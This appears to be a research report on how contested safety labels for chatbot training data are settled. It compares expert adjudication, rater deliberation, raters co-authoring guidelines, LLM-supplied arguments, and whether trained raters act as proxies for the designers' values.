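*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) compares expert and lay ratings of a chatbot's safety. In its 350 conversations, people tried to provoke the chatbot into unsafe replies. A group of 104 lay raters in the United States, recruited to balance age and ethnic group, judged every conversation. This count excludes 19 raters whom the researchers removed for poor work. In-house experts supplied gold labels. One expert gave a label and a reason, and a pool of five verified it.

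Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *All that Agrees Is Not Gold*, analysed the differences:

| | Experts: safe | Experts: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Lay majority: safe | 46% | 30% |
| Lay majority: unsafe | 4% | 20% |

The experts and the lay majority disagreed on 34% of the conversations, compared with about 50% expected from a coin toss. The experts labelled exactly half of the conversations, 175, as unsafe, and the lay majority called about 105 of those safe. If the experts' gold labels replaced the lay ones, the labels on those 105 would match the view of only a minority of the lay raters.

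In one conversation, a user asks why Asian people are "so scrawny", and the chatbot answers that it may not be the best one to ask and asks why the user wants to know. The experts labelled the reply unsafe on grounds of bias, but 70 of the 104 raters called it safe. If a firm used an ordinary panel of three, drawn at random from the 104, all three would say "safe" about 30% of the time. With no disagreement to resolve, the conversation would never reach an expert.

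Another user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user gets back. The experts said "unsafe", as did 71% of Black raters, 70% of Latine raters, 59% of Asian raters and 44% of White raters. A panel of three Black raters drawn at random would have an "unsafe" majority about 80% of the time, compared with about 41% for three White raters. If the firm's raters were mostly White, a vote might have overruled the judgment that most Black raters shared, and an expert's ruling could preserve it.

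A third disagreement seems to be more about company policy. A user chatted happily about setting off fireworks on the Fourth of July, and the experts labelled the conversation unsafe because it discussed regulated goods. American raters might reasonably see nothing wrong, since fireworks rules vary from state to state. The experts' knowledge of what the company wants its chatbot to avoid is useful, but it isn't moral insight.

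The two groups' reasons also differed. Experts cited bias related to inherited attributes about twice as often as lay raters (24.6% versus 11.6%), and bias related to gender or sexuality about four times as often (11.5% versus 2.8%). Lay raters more often cited harmful advice. On conversations about gender and sexism, lay raters agreed fairly well with each other but poorly with the experts, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

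Wang and colleagues suggest treating such gaps as differences in expertise: the experts know the institution's policies, and lay raters know how a remark affects them in their own lives. That seems right for the fireworks, and for an insult whose force only its targets recognise. But it leaves open whose judgment should prevail when both sides understand the policy and the insult and still disagree about how bad the insult is.

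The 34% doesn't predict how often trained raters would disagree with experts, because the dataset was designed to capture different opinions rather than to teach a standard. Wang and colleagues also have no information about the experts' backgrounds. It would help to know whether the five people who verified each label differed from one another in the ways the 104 did.

### What a ruling can fix

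Adjudication catches mistakes. Raters get tired, misread long conversations, press the wrong button and miss things a specialist would notice, so even a majority can be wrong. Adjudication also makes the expert accountable for the decision. If three raters vote two to one that a joke about religion is harmful, no single person is responsible for that judgment. When an expert rules, a believer or a colleague could ask that expert for reasons, provided the firm records who ruled and why.

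The same arrangement can cause one person's values to be treated as a correction. The experts who supplied the gold labels for DICES are among the staff who write guidelines for raters and oversee safety tests. People in that position can readily tell whether a label follows the guideline, but they will have trouble noticing that the guideline is unfair to religious believers, because a ruling that follows it will look correct to them.

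The expert can find some of the contested cases that never split the raters by auditing a sample of the unanimous items. In the invented batch of 1,000, about 858 items are unanimous after training, and about 86 of those are contested jokes. If she reviews a random tenth of the unanimous items, she will see about nine of these jokes, in addition to the 14 she gets from split votes.

But the audit will miss this disagreement if the expert checks only whether the raters applied the guideline. She will approve nearly all nine, since following the guideline is what made the raters unanimous. The firm could instead give the sample to three people who haven't been trained on the guideline and ask for their own views. At least some of the three should be people the jokes are about. If they dissent at the original rate of 0.4, they will split on about six of the nine, showing the firm that its unanimous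 labels hid a dispute.

The firm can also keep a record of the dispute after a ruling. In the tutoring project, a senior researcher reviewed 57 items that had passed the first check but that a later rater thought belonged to a different kind of risk. The team removed 21 and kept the other 36 with a flag showing that they could fit more than one category. Adding a similar flag to the joke would take almost no effort, and engineers could then decide whether to train a chatbot on the "harmful" label as if it were undisputed. Aroyo and colleagues publish every rater's labels beside the experts', so anyone can see that 70 people disagreed with the ruling on the "scrawny" conversation.

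## Deliberation among raters

A firm can let the raters who disagree about the head-covering joke exchange reasons, instead of asking an expert to rule on it. The raters may still disagree afterwards, but the discussion can bring out reasons that a vote would not.

A rater who called the joke harmless may change her label after the discussion for different reasons, all of which lead to the same final label. She may have corrected an error, for example if she thought the joke was about hats until a colleague pointed to the line that names the religion. The group may have filled a gap in the guideline by agreeing that affectionate teasing counts as mockery. Or she may have yielded to pressure because two people kept disagreeing with her and she wanted to move on to the next item.

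### Arguing about questions with a right answer

In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) tested deliberation on questions that have a right answer under the guideline. Mechanical Turk workers read a sentence and said whether it showed that a certain person had lived in a certain place. Some of the rules were counter-intuitive. Working in a place doesn't count as living there, but holding national office does, so a sentence that merely calls Ian Khama the president of Botswana counts as showing that he lived there.

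The procedure has three steps:

1. **Assess:** a worker answers the question.
2. **Justify:** she explains her answer in her own words, if the system doesn't yet have an argument for it.
3. **Reconsider:** she reads an earlier worker's argument for the opposite answer, if there is one, and keeps or changes her own.

The workers never meet. If a worker writes a justification and then changes her answer, the system discards the justification because it didn't convince the person who wrote it.

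In one experiment, workers who only assessed the sentences were right 59% of the time, and workers who went through all three steps were right 71% of the time. The second group was already at 66% before reading any counter-arguments, so having to write down reasons may have helped by itself. (The researchers can't rule out that different kinds of people stayed to finish the longer task.)

Drapeau and colleagues also report a larger rise in individual accuracy, from 58% to 78%, but part of it comes from selection. The 78% figure covers only "discerning workers", whose justifications scored as complex on a readability formula. These workers were already right 63% of the time before they reconsidered. With this filter, the full procedure reached 84% accuracy, compared with 58% for a majority vote at the same cost.

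The researchers had picked very hard sentences, on which the majority was often wrong, and hiring more voters barely helped. In a discussion, a worker who remembers the rule about national office can remind people who have forgotten it and would otherwise outvote her. One weakness of the test is that the right answer for all 20 sentences was yes, so anything that nudged people towards yes would have raised the score, whether or not they had understood the argument.

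Arguments also led workers astray. In an early prototype, almost as many workers gave up right answers because of bad arguments as adopted them because of good ones. The net gain in accuracy doesn't show this. A rise from 66% to 71% could mean that about 15% of the wrong answers were corrected and no right ones were lost, or that 34% of the wrong answers were corrected and 10% of the right ones were lost.

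When the researchers wrote better counter-arguments themselves, workers changed 46% of their answers, compared with 20% when other workers wrote the counter-arguments. But the share of changes that ended at the right answer was about the same. Final accuracy was 80% with the researchers' arguments and 71% with the workers', a difference that could be due to chance.

Drapeau and colleagues could notice the damage because they had an answer key. A firm whose raters argue about the head-covering joke has no answer key, so it would see only that some raters had changed their labels. The readability filter is also harder to defend for the joke. Someone who writes complex sentences may be better at applying a rule about national office, but that doesn't make her a better judge of whether a joke demeans believers.

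### Allowing a dispute to remain unresolved

Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, did not assume that every dispute should end in agreement. They gave workers a factual task like the one in MicroTalk and a more subjective one, judging whether Amazon product reviews were sarcastic. Five earlier raters had split three to two on each of the 40 reviews.

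The main experiment had 316 participants. Each person first labelled ten items alone. The system then formed groups of three, with exactly one dissenter on each disputed item. The groups discussed these items by text chat under invented names, in two rounds that started an hour apart. Everyone had to post at least one comment in each round. Each person then chose a label again, with the extra option "irresolvable". Nobody saw the others' new answers until the whole group had finished.

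The researchers counted a dispute as resolved only if everyone in the group chose the same one of the two original labels. They then used a statistical model to estimate which features made this more or less likely. Raising *e* to the power of each of the model's coefficients gives the change in the odds:

| Feature of the dispute | Odds of resolution |
|---|---|
| All members, instead of none, blamed personal taste | About one-ninth |
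| All members, instead of none, blamed a fuzzy definition | About a quarter |
| All members, instead of none, blamed contradictory evidence in the text | About a quarter |
| Members wrote equal amounts, instead of one writing almost nothing | About a quarter |
| Two people faced one, instead of one facing one | About half |

A group with a 50% chance of settling its dispute would therefore have about a 10% chance if all its members attributed the dispute to taste. These estimates have wide margins of error. The workers also named the causes after the discussion, so some may have blamed taste because they had failed to agree.

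Disputes about sarcasm were no harder to resolve than factual ones after controlling for the other features in the model. But workers on the factual task said they could settle disagreements by consulting the definition, while those judging sarcasm complained that they had little to consult. This evidence suggests that raters would probably struggle to resolve a dispute about the head-covering joke, since they could reasonably attribute it to either personal taste or the vagueness of "mocks".

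The finding about equal contributions surprised the researchers. On factual questions, groups whose members all wrote about the same amount were also less likely to settle on the *right* answer. Perhaps in the best discussions, one person had spotted something and explained it to the others. When there is no right answer, though, one person may dominate a discussion only because they are more willing to keep writing.

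In two smaller control groups, 24 people reconsidered their answers alone, and 26 learned how the other members had voted but didn't discuss the item. Neither group became detectably more accurate on the factual task, but the people who talked did, which suggests that hearing reasons helped and that merely learning the votes did not. This counts against procedures that show a dissenter the other labels and ask her to try again, as the project on Indian news reports did. However, the comparison left out answers of "irresolvable", so giving up on a hard case did not lower the score.

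*On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024) describes a project on toxic speech recordings that kept a similar option. Each rater reviewed the majority's labels and flagged any that she rejected. She then explained her objection to the group, which usually reached a consensus. If it didn't, the recording was labeled "No consensus". A separate label, "Cannot say", meant that the raters *agreed* that nobody could tell whether the recording was toxic. Under these rules, a lone dissenter on the head-covering joke would get to explain her objection to the group, whereas dissenting paid workers in the tutoring project were outvoted two to one.

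Designers can also deal with a lasting dispute by deleting the item. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of whether AI agents notice and avoid risks, dropped four samples because each had more than one defensible label. That's reasonable if the aim is to score a model against clear answers. But if a safety test dropped every joke like the one about the head covering, a chatbot could pass without being tested on the kind of case people argue about.

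### Sending unclear items for context and disputed ones for discussion

Discussion may be a waste of time if raters disagree because they can't tell what an item means. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, therefore measure two things separately: *ambiguity*, when individual raters are unsure of their own scores, and *disagreement*, when their judgments conflict. Each rater gives a range of scores she would accept instead of a single number. An item's ambiguity is the average width of these ranges. For two raters, disagreement is the average of this quantity:

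width of the other rater's range − share of one's own range that overlaps it

The disagreement formula includes the width of the ranges because wide ranges tend to overlap by chance. On a scale of harm from 0 to 1, one rater might give the head-covering joke 0.1 to 0.3 and another 0.7 to 0.9. Both ranges are 0.2 wide, so ambiguity is 0.2. They don't overlap, so disagreement is 0.2 − 0 = 0.2. If both raters instead choose 0.2 to 0.8, because they can't tell whether the user is a believer joking about her own family, ambiguity rises to 0.6. The ranges now overlap completely, so disagreement falls to 0.6 − 1 = −0.4.

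Items with high ambiguity get more context, such as the message a comment replies to. Items with high disagreement go to a new group of two or three people, who discuss the item and write a guideline that would prevent similar disputes. The designers add that guideline to everyone's instructions.

Chen and Zhang tried this on 50 word pairs, scored for similarity, and 50 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, scored for toxicity. In one comment, somebody tells another person to look something up on Google because they are an adult, and adds "lol". Groups discussed items like this one and had to propose a guideline before they could leave. The researchers removed duplicates and lightly edited the wording, which left six new rules for word similarity and five for toxicity. Other raters then scored the items with these rules in front of them.

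Among the tenth of items with the most disagreement, disagreement fell by 22.2% for word similarity and 11.2% for toxicity. The new raters hadn't taken part in the discussions, so group pressure can't explain the fall. However, a tenth of 50 is only five items, and items picked for extreme scores tend to look less extreme when measured again. Another set of raters saw added context instead of new rules, and their disagreement on the same items did not fall significantly, which suggests the rules had some effect of their own.

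Neither remedy worked well when applied to all items. Adding context reduced ambiguity, but average disagreement rose by 2.06% for word similarity and 3.54% for toxicity. Neither increase met the researchers' threshold for significance. Adding the new guidelines had no significant effect.

The wording of the guidelines may explain this. Under one guideline, "statements about policies not people are not considered toxic", which is clear but covers few comments. Under another, demeaning or condescending statements are likely to be toxic. Raters who disagree about whether a remark is toxic may well disagree about whether it's condescending, just as they disagree about whether the head-covering joke "mocks" anyone.

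When rating word similarity, raters who used the guidelines disagreed less on the most disputed word pairs but became less sure of their own scores. One guideline counts opposites such as "light" and "dark" as similar, and Chen and Zhang suspect that the rules made raters aware of considerations they had overlooked. Raters may have been more certain before only because they had thought of fewer possibilities.

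Cost is another reason to sort the items first. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) finds that raters disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts in HateXplain, a hate speech dataset. Chen and Zhang paid each participant $20 for an hour with ten discussions. At that rate, having three people discuss each of the roughly 7,500 disputed posts would cost about $45,000.

### Raters as co-authors of the guideline

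In Judgment Sieve, raters write new rules with only light editing. Other projects give them a smaller share of the writing.

Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues (2024), in *Annotator in the Loop*, worked with seven raters in the United States to label 11,973 comments from news sites. The labels included compassion, respect, alienation and moral outrage. The researchers started with definitions based on social science, then held three 90-minute training sessions in which small groups labelled examples, discussed their disagreements and said where the definitions were hard to apply. The researchers revised the definitions in response and froze them when training ended, but weekly meetings about difficult comments continued.

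For the five labels that could be compared with an older dataset, α averaged 0.248 higher than among crowdworkers who used a fixed template and had no discussions. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of deliberation, because the researchers also interviewed and chose their raters, hired them for ten weeks, and used a model to find comments likely to show the qualities in question. Any of these could have raised α.

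Although the written definitions no longer changed, one rater said that the annotators had to devise more specific ones as the project went on. Another said that the group's debates about how to read the definitions affected its ratings. The raters had helped to write the official guideline, but they still seem to have developed an unofficial one, which is the problem that Krippendorff warned about.

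The group's makeup also limited which disagreements were likely to come up in discussion. None of the seven raters described themselves as politically centrist or right of centre, and one said it was very hard to remain unbiased about far-right politics. A conservative might have had a different idea of when a comment about immigration expresses moral outrage.

Raters can also discuss examples before a detailed guideline exists. In *Counter with Evidence!* (2026), a project on replying to hate speech, six raters independently labelled 500 examples and disagreed substantially. They then went through the examples together, and their discussions led to written definitions and decision rules for five types of hate speech, including stereotypes and dehumanising language.

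*In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2022) asks raters to find gaps in a guideline but leaves the decisions to the requester, the person who commissions the labels. Raters first search the internet for pictures that the instructions don't clearly cover and give each a short name. The requester then marks some of these pictures "yes" or "no". Finally, raters label the real data with those decisions in front of them.

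The test question was "Is there a dog in this image?" One worker submitted a Chihuahua labelled "toy dog", which taught the researchers that the term can mean a small breed as well as a plaything. Another sent a photograph of a man, which the researchers took for spam until they recognised him as the television personality Dog the Bounty Hunter. Showing workers the examples that others had already found also seemed to help. The share of suitable examples rose from 60% to 93%, though each condition had only 15 examples.

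The requester's rulings had a large effect on the labels. In one version of the task, the requester wanted wolves and foxes to count as dogs. Workers gave the requester's answer 70.1% of the time without examples, 66.4% with randomly chosen example pictures, and 91.0% when they saw the names of the unclear cases and the rulings on them.

| Project | Who finds the gap | Who decides | Who applies the rule |
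|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Zhang | Raters whose scores conflict | Discussion groups, with light editing by researchers | Other raters |
| Schmer-Galunder and colleagues | Raters in training | Researchers, using raters' feedback | The same raters |
| Pradhan and colleagues | Workers searching for unclear cases | The requester | Other workers |

Someone training a self-driving car to avoid animals may well want it to treat wolves as dogs, and no worker can contradict her about what she wants. The joke is different because whether it is harmful is a moral question. Under the three-stage procedure, a believer could submit a joke that her own family tells and name the gap in the guideline "teasing among ourselves". The requester would then decide whether such a joke was harmful. The believer would have helped make the guideline clearer, but she would have had no vote on the moral question she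 raised. If a discussion group wrote the rule, she would have a say in it, but so would two strangers the firm happened to hire.

### Telling a changed mind from pressure

Papers often report that raters settled their differences by talking. In *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026), for example, two raters judged whether language models' answers endorsed or enabled something dangerous. They resolved their disagreements on a shared set of 45 answers through discussion, without a third person. This is an efficient way to get a final label, but "resolved through discussion" could mean a corrected error, a new understanding of the rule, or one rater giving way.

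High agreement after a discussion doesn't show that raters agree independently. In *DeliChess* (2026), a dataset of group conversations about chess puzzles, twelve trainee raters labelled 34 remarks and matched the reference labels 65.4% of the time on average. After they saw the reference labels and revised their own, the figure rose to 92.3%. The paper warns that the second figure measures how responsive the trainees were, not independent agreement.

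Schaekermann and colleagues tested for groupthink, the tendency to fall in with the majority, in 136 groups where two people initially disagreed with the third. In about half of the groups, everyone eventually accepted the majority's original label. The rest either stayed unresolved or adopted the dissenter's label. The researchers concluded that their procedure discourages groupthink.

This even split is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the half that did not end with the majority's label combines unresolved disputes with those the dissenter won. If, hypothetically, 68 groups ended with the majority's label, 58 stayed unresolved and ten adopted the dissenter's, the split would still be even, but the dissenter would have lost 68 of the 78 resolved disputes. Some of those dissenters might have been persuaded by a good argument, and others might have given in because they were tired of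 being outnumbered.

The experiment removed several sources of pressure to agree. People used invented names, changed their labels privately and could declare a case irresolvable. But the experiment also offered a bonus of 50 cents for each case in which the whole group gave the correct expert answer, compared with a dollar for a full stage of work. A dissenter who couldn't persuade the other two could get the bonus only by joining them. The pressure on a rater in a company is probably greater, since she may know her colleagues by name and may be fired if her labels differ too often from the designers'.

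To tell the outcomes apart, a firm would have to save each rater's first label, her final label and her reason for changing it. It would also need to ask her own view of the joke, separately from what she thinks the guideline requires. The evidence to look for would be different in each case:

- **A corrected error** should come with something specific that she had missed, such as the line naming the religion. Other raters who had missed it should also change their labels when they see it, even if nobody tells them how the group voted.
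- **A filled gap** should leave a new sentence in the guideline. Raters who read that sentence but never joined the discussion should give the agreed label, while the original dissenter may still personally find the joke harmless.
- **Yielding to pressure** should depend on the number of opponents. She would change her label after learning only the votes, and more readily against four people than against one. If the firm asked her privately about a similar joke a week later, she would tend to go back to her first answer.

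The firm could randomly assign dissenters to see the other raters' reasons, their votes, both or neither. The control groups in the experiment on sarcasm and factual questions came close to this design, but their results show how accurate people were on factual questions, not how often they gave way on contested ones.

When a label is contested, deliberation may also change a rater's moral view. She might hear a believer describe years of such jokes from strangers and come to think that this one is harmful. This differs from correcting a mistake, clarifying the clause, or giving in to pressure. She should still give the new label when the firm asks her in private, and her own view should have changed too. Deliberation is most valuable in such cases, but only if someone in the group has had the relevant experience that the others lack.

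A group of like-minded people is unlikely to produce that kind of change. In *Conversational Agents to Facilitate Deliberation on Harmful Content in WhatsApp Groups* (2024), some WhatsApp users doubted that a software agent leading their groups in discussing harmful messages would help where opinions were already strong. One said that the worst hate speech tends to circulate in echo chambers.

### Discussion with a language model

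Raters can now get opposing arguments from a language model instead of a colleague. The model can supply one for every item at very little cost, which would remove the main obstacle to deliberation on large datasets.

People respond to such arguments. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of how plausible answers to common-sense questions were. Ratings changed when people also read a model's case for or against an answer, and the arguments could make people more accepting of implausible answers, even though the questions concerned everyday knowledge, where one might expect people to trust themselves.

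In another experiment, reported in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), participants were right 45.7% of the time before reading a model's analysis and 57.5% of the time afterwards. But all but one of the models tested also caused noticeable harm. Some participants seem to have fixed on a detail that the analysis made prominent. The early MicroTalk prototype had a similar problem, because both good and bad arguments changed people's answers.

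Raters may welcome help from a language model. In *Can LLMs Assist Annotators in Identifying Morality Frames?* (2025), nine people looked for moral themes in social media posts about vaccination. Eight of them called the task hard or very hard without help, and all nine found it easier when a model supplied labels and explanations. Their survey answers don't show whether the explanations helped them understand the posts or spared them from making up their own minds.

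A model could also shift many raters in the same direction, whereas two colleagues who talk a rater out of her view of the joke affect only one group. If every rater in the firm reads the same model's argument, κ could rise even though the guideline has not become clearer. The direction of the shift would depend partly on which model the firm chose. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* compared the safety labels that different language models gave to the same chatbot answers and found that every pair of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of them.

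Replacing the human group with a panel of models brings other difficulties. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), models gave in to a fully argued objection 56.1% of the time on average, but to one casual style of objection 84.5% of the time. In *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026), models acting out a jury's deliberations had the opposite problem, tending to stick to their first votes, so the discussion changed little. The paper recommends comparing the panel members' first and final votes. This check would work just as well for a group of people discussing the head-covering joke.

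## Whether trained raters are proxies for expert values

Raters who discuss the head-covering joke get some say in how the firm reads its guideline. In most of the projects described so far, though, the designers wrote the text, fixed the gold labels and decided which raters could stay. A critic can build a short argument on that:

1. The guideline settles a contested moral question, such as whether affectionate teasing about a religious practice is harmful.
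2. Selection and training make a rater's label depend on the guideline and not on her own view.
3. Someone whose verdict depends on another person's judgment in this way is that person's proxy.

If all three premises are true, trained raters are proxies for the people who wrote the guideline. Fifty raters might produce a million labels, and the moral judgment in them would still be that of the few people who wrote the clause. Critics usually add that this is bad, but that is a separate claim and needs its own defence.

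The third premise is close to a definition, though not everyone who applies someone else's rule is a proxy. A judge, for example, applies statutes she didn't write, but legislators who dislike her reading have to pass a new law. Designers who dislike a rater's reading can overrule her, and they can dismiss her if she persists. A rater therefore has to follow what the authors want as well as what they wrote, so "proxy" seems a fair word for her.

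A trained rater can be a proxy for the experts who wrote the guidelines even if she never disagrees with them. For example, she may think a joke is harmful when a clause in the guidelines implies the same. She is still a proxy if she would have labeled the joke harmless had the experts decided that it was.

### Three roles a rater can have

Whether a firm should want its raters to be proxies depends on what it needs them for. Coyne distinguishes three roles. In the extension role, raters act as proxies by applying the designers' judgments to cases the designers can't get to. In the evidence role, raters tell the designers something they didn't know, which may be a fact or a community's opinion. In the authority role, raters decide on behalf of the public, and their decision gives the designers a reason to act even if the decision is wrong.

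A pharmacist's knowledge makes her label count as evidence. The vote of a representative panel, which Coyne compares to a "mini-legislature", has authority because of who its members are. A lone rater lacks this authority, which comes from choosing the group randomly or representatively and probably also requires the designers to agree to be bound by the vote.

Each role calls for a different way of running the project:

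| Role | Whom to hire | A suitable question | How to check the labels | What to do with a split vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Gold labels and inter-rater agreement | Usually treat it as noise and keep one label |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | "Given what you know, is this true?" | Inter-rater agreement | Usually keep one label |
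| Evidence about public opinion | A representative sample, or people who know the public's views well | "Would most people find this offensive?" | Neither gold labels nor agreement | Record the percentage |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | "Should the system be able to produce this?" | Neither gold labels nor agreement | Whatever is fair, perhaps majority rule |

Real projects often mix these. Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension, but points out that its screening included a question about which groups' sensitive speech candidates could recognise, which makes more sense if raters are there to supply evidence. Anthropic's early assistant had the opposite mixture. Its raters mostly used their own judgment, but the researchers added theirs through a chat channel for hard cases.

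Coyne thinks some mixtures can work, but calls the combination of extension and authority "flatly inconsistent". A panel has authority only if it represents the public independently of what the designers want. Choosing members who agree with the designers, calibrating them on worked examples and overruling them when they disagree all remove that independence.

Screening alone can make raters unrepresentative of the public. Even if the candidates in the earlier test of 20 jokes had been a random sample of the public, the people hired would not have been, because the firm kept only those who mostly shared the designers' view of the contested jokes.

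Coyne argues that raters can have authority over designers even though the designers set up the whole process, just as governments create independent agencies and then leave them alone. On this view, a firm can write the question for raters and still give up control of the answer. But a firm gives up very little control when its guideline already includes a ruling on the case, as with affectionate teasing.

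### A dose, a song lyric and an election

Coyne would choose the role according to what makes an answer right. If a chatbot tells someone how much of a medicine to take, the safety of the dose doesn't depend on what anyone believes, so the firm needs evidence about a fact. It should hire people who know about medicines, and if most of them reject the designers' gold label, the label is probably wrong. Voting also helps, because if five pharmacists are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them is right about 94% of the time.

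Whether it is offensive for a chatbot to repeat an offensive word from a popular song is a different sort of question. Coyne thinks the answer depends on a community's standards, so raters supply evidence about those standards. If 60% of a representative sample find it offensive, 60% is the finding. (It still doesn't say what the chatbot should do, particularly if the word is a slur and the people it targets are mostly in the 60%.)

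Coyne's political example is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. Who won is a matter of fact, but he argues that the choice between answering and refusing raises a question of democratic legitimacy, so a representative panel should decide. This case is the most awkward for his view, since if the panel voted for refusal, the chatbot would withhold a plain fact because many people would rather not hear it. Coyne allows that a panel's discretion may need limits, and a limit seems justified here.

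The head-covering joke is hard to classify. If "harmful" means "offensive by the community's standards", a survey can supply the evidence. But where reasonable people persistently disagree and neither facts nor social standards settle the matter, Coyne says that only extension or authority can work. Most contested labels, as this report uses the term, are like this. A firm that trains its raters on a clause and tests them on gold labels has therefore chosen extension, even if it calls the result something else.

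### Guidelines that follow public opinion

The first premise assumes that the moral judgment in the guideline belongs to its designers, but they may have tried to leave their own opinions out. Coyne's rule against mixing extension with evidence has an exception for designers who want their labels to match what the community thinks. In that case, raters who extend the designers' judgment indirectly extend the community's, and the firm should choose them for how well they know the community rather than how well they know the designers.

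Google's instructions to represent local cultural standards have this form. A firm means such an instruction if it would change the guideline when a good survey contradicted it, rather than explain the survey away.

Even authors who would change a guideline to match survey results have to decide whose opinion to follow. Suppose that 3% of a country's people wear a head covering, and that 60% of them find jokes about it harmful, compared with 25% of everyone else. In a representative survey, about 26% of the public will find the jokes harmful, so a guideline that follows the majority will allow them. A guideline that follows most of the people who wear the head covering will not. Both guidelines reflect real opinions accurately, and the authors can't use a survey to choose between them. The first premise therefore holds in a weaker form, which is that the authors decide whose view counts but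 not what that view is.

Raters can also fail to be proxies for anyone's values because the guideline doesn't settle the moral questions. Coyne remarks that instructions such as "avoid harmfulness" are so thin that they hardly contain any of the designers' preferences. Raters given only such instructions have to make the moral judgments themselves.

### Selection and discretion

The second premise conflates selection with training. A trained rater may set her own view aside, but a rater chosen because she already agreed with the designers reports her own view every time, so the premise is strictly false of her. The designers still control the result, just as someone who packs a jury controls the verdict even though each juror votes sincerely.

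So the critic should restate the premise as a claim about the dataset. The labels come to depend on what the designers think, whether the designers screen out dissenters or teach them to follow the clause. This version is harder to answer, because if a rater honestly says that she always says what she believes, that no longer counts against it.

Raters' discretion does count against the claim that they are proxies for expert values. The evidence on incitement and microaggressions showed that raters who share a detailed rule can still disagree where it uses a moral word. *Who and What?* (2026), an analysis of how raters' labels vary, suggests that much of the variation may come from how individual raters differ over particular items, more than from raters' measured characteristics or the items alone. Vague instructions leave even more room for discretion. Coyne points to OpenAI's request that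 raters check whether answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". A rater can't tell from those words whether to apply company policy, her own standards or the community's. If raters guess differently, the dataset mixes all three.

A rater can therefore be a proxy for the experts who wrote the guidelines on one label but not on the next. She follows their judgment on jokes that the clause covers, but decides for herself whether an ambiguous remark counts as mockery, until the firm corrects her on that too.

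### Raters with no settled view

Part of the worry about proxies is that training overrides what raters really value. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, question whether raters always have a value to override. They draw on survey research going back to Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political question at different times were often only weakly related. Ghafouri and colleagues call an answer with no opinion behind it a "non-attitude". An answer that someone puts together on the spot, from whatever considerations come to mind, is a "constructed preference".

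In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot conversations, one person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to the same cautious answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, and classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. Most of the inconsistent scores on value-laden exchanges were constructed preferences, so those raters may well have cared about the subject.

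The most relevant result for harm labels comes from a second dataset, which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) describe in *PluriHarms*. They had 100 people score 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). They told the raters to use their own values and judgment, so these were not people trained on a guideline.

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each rater and theme:

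inconsistency = variance of her scores within the theme / variance expected in a random set of her scores of the same size

Raters in the more consistent half gave scores about 13 points higher, on average, than those in the less consistent half. In the paper, filtering out the inconsistent raters flipped the majority's harm label on 18.6% of requests.

The details in the appendix don't quite match that figure. The researchers simulated panels of five raters and counted a request as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels drawn only from the consistent half changed the label on 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%), and panels drawn only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7%, so the headline figure may combine them.

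A bigger problem with the ratio is that one theme can contain both mild and alarming requests, since Li and colleagues chose requests across that range. A rater who gives 90 to anything that mentions self-harm, and low scores to other topics, will look very consistent. But a rater who judges every request by its details, regardless of topic, will have a ratio near 1, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences. Some of the 13-point gap may therefore reflect the difference between people who react to topics and people who read closely.

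The paper's comparison of reworded requests is a better measure of whether people had settled views. For three pairs of requests that the researchers judged to mean the same thing, 71% of people's paired scores were within 15 points of each other, and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. With only three pairs, these percentages could easily differ for other requests, but they suggest that most people had fairly steady views and a sizeable minority did not.

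A rater who has never thought about jokes on head coverings loses little when the guideline supplies an answer, which helps the firm respond to one half of the critic's case. But if she has no view of her own, her label depends entirely on the guideline. That supports the other half of the critic's case, because it makes her a more complete proxy than a rater who follows a clause she dislikes.

Ghafouri and colleagues did not find that people who have put up with such jokes for years have steadier views. Neither demographic traits nor experience of online toxicity predicted consistency to any useful degree, though the ratio they used has the weakness just described.

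### Who is responsible for a proxy's label

People appoint proxies all the time, for example to vote at a shareholders' meeting, and nobody thinks less of the arrangement as long as everyone knows whose vote it is. Coyne sees a positive advantage in it. If raters only extend the developer's judgment, the developer stays fully responsible for what the chatbot does. Under the other two roles, it has some grounds for saying that it was right not to interfere with the raters, and responsibility spreads. A developer whose chatbot has told a cruel joke can't blame proxies for the choice of standard. (It can still *claim* that the public chose, which is a problem of misattribution.)

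A company also has some right to decide how its product talks, and outsiders have little standing to complain about the tone. Coyne thinks this settles questions of style, such as whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, largely in favour of extension.

The same argument is weaker for the joke. Coyne himself warns that extension risks elitism and paternalism because it gives an arbitrary few the power to decide. A company that takes full responsibility for a bad rule about religious mockery is easier to hold to account than one that blames its raters, but the rule still affects believers.

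Hiring more believers as raters wouldn't change that. Coyne argues that if the aim is to reproduce the designers' judgment, complaints that the raters are unrepresentative are misplaced, and we would expect the best raters to resemble the designers. To have a say in the moral question, believers need to help write the guidelines or sit on a panel whose decisions the firm has agreed to accept.

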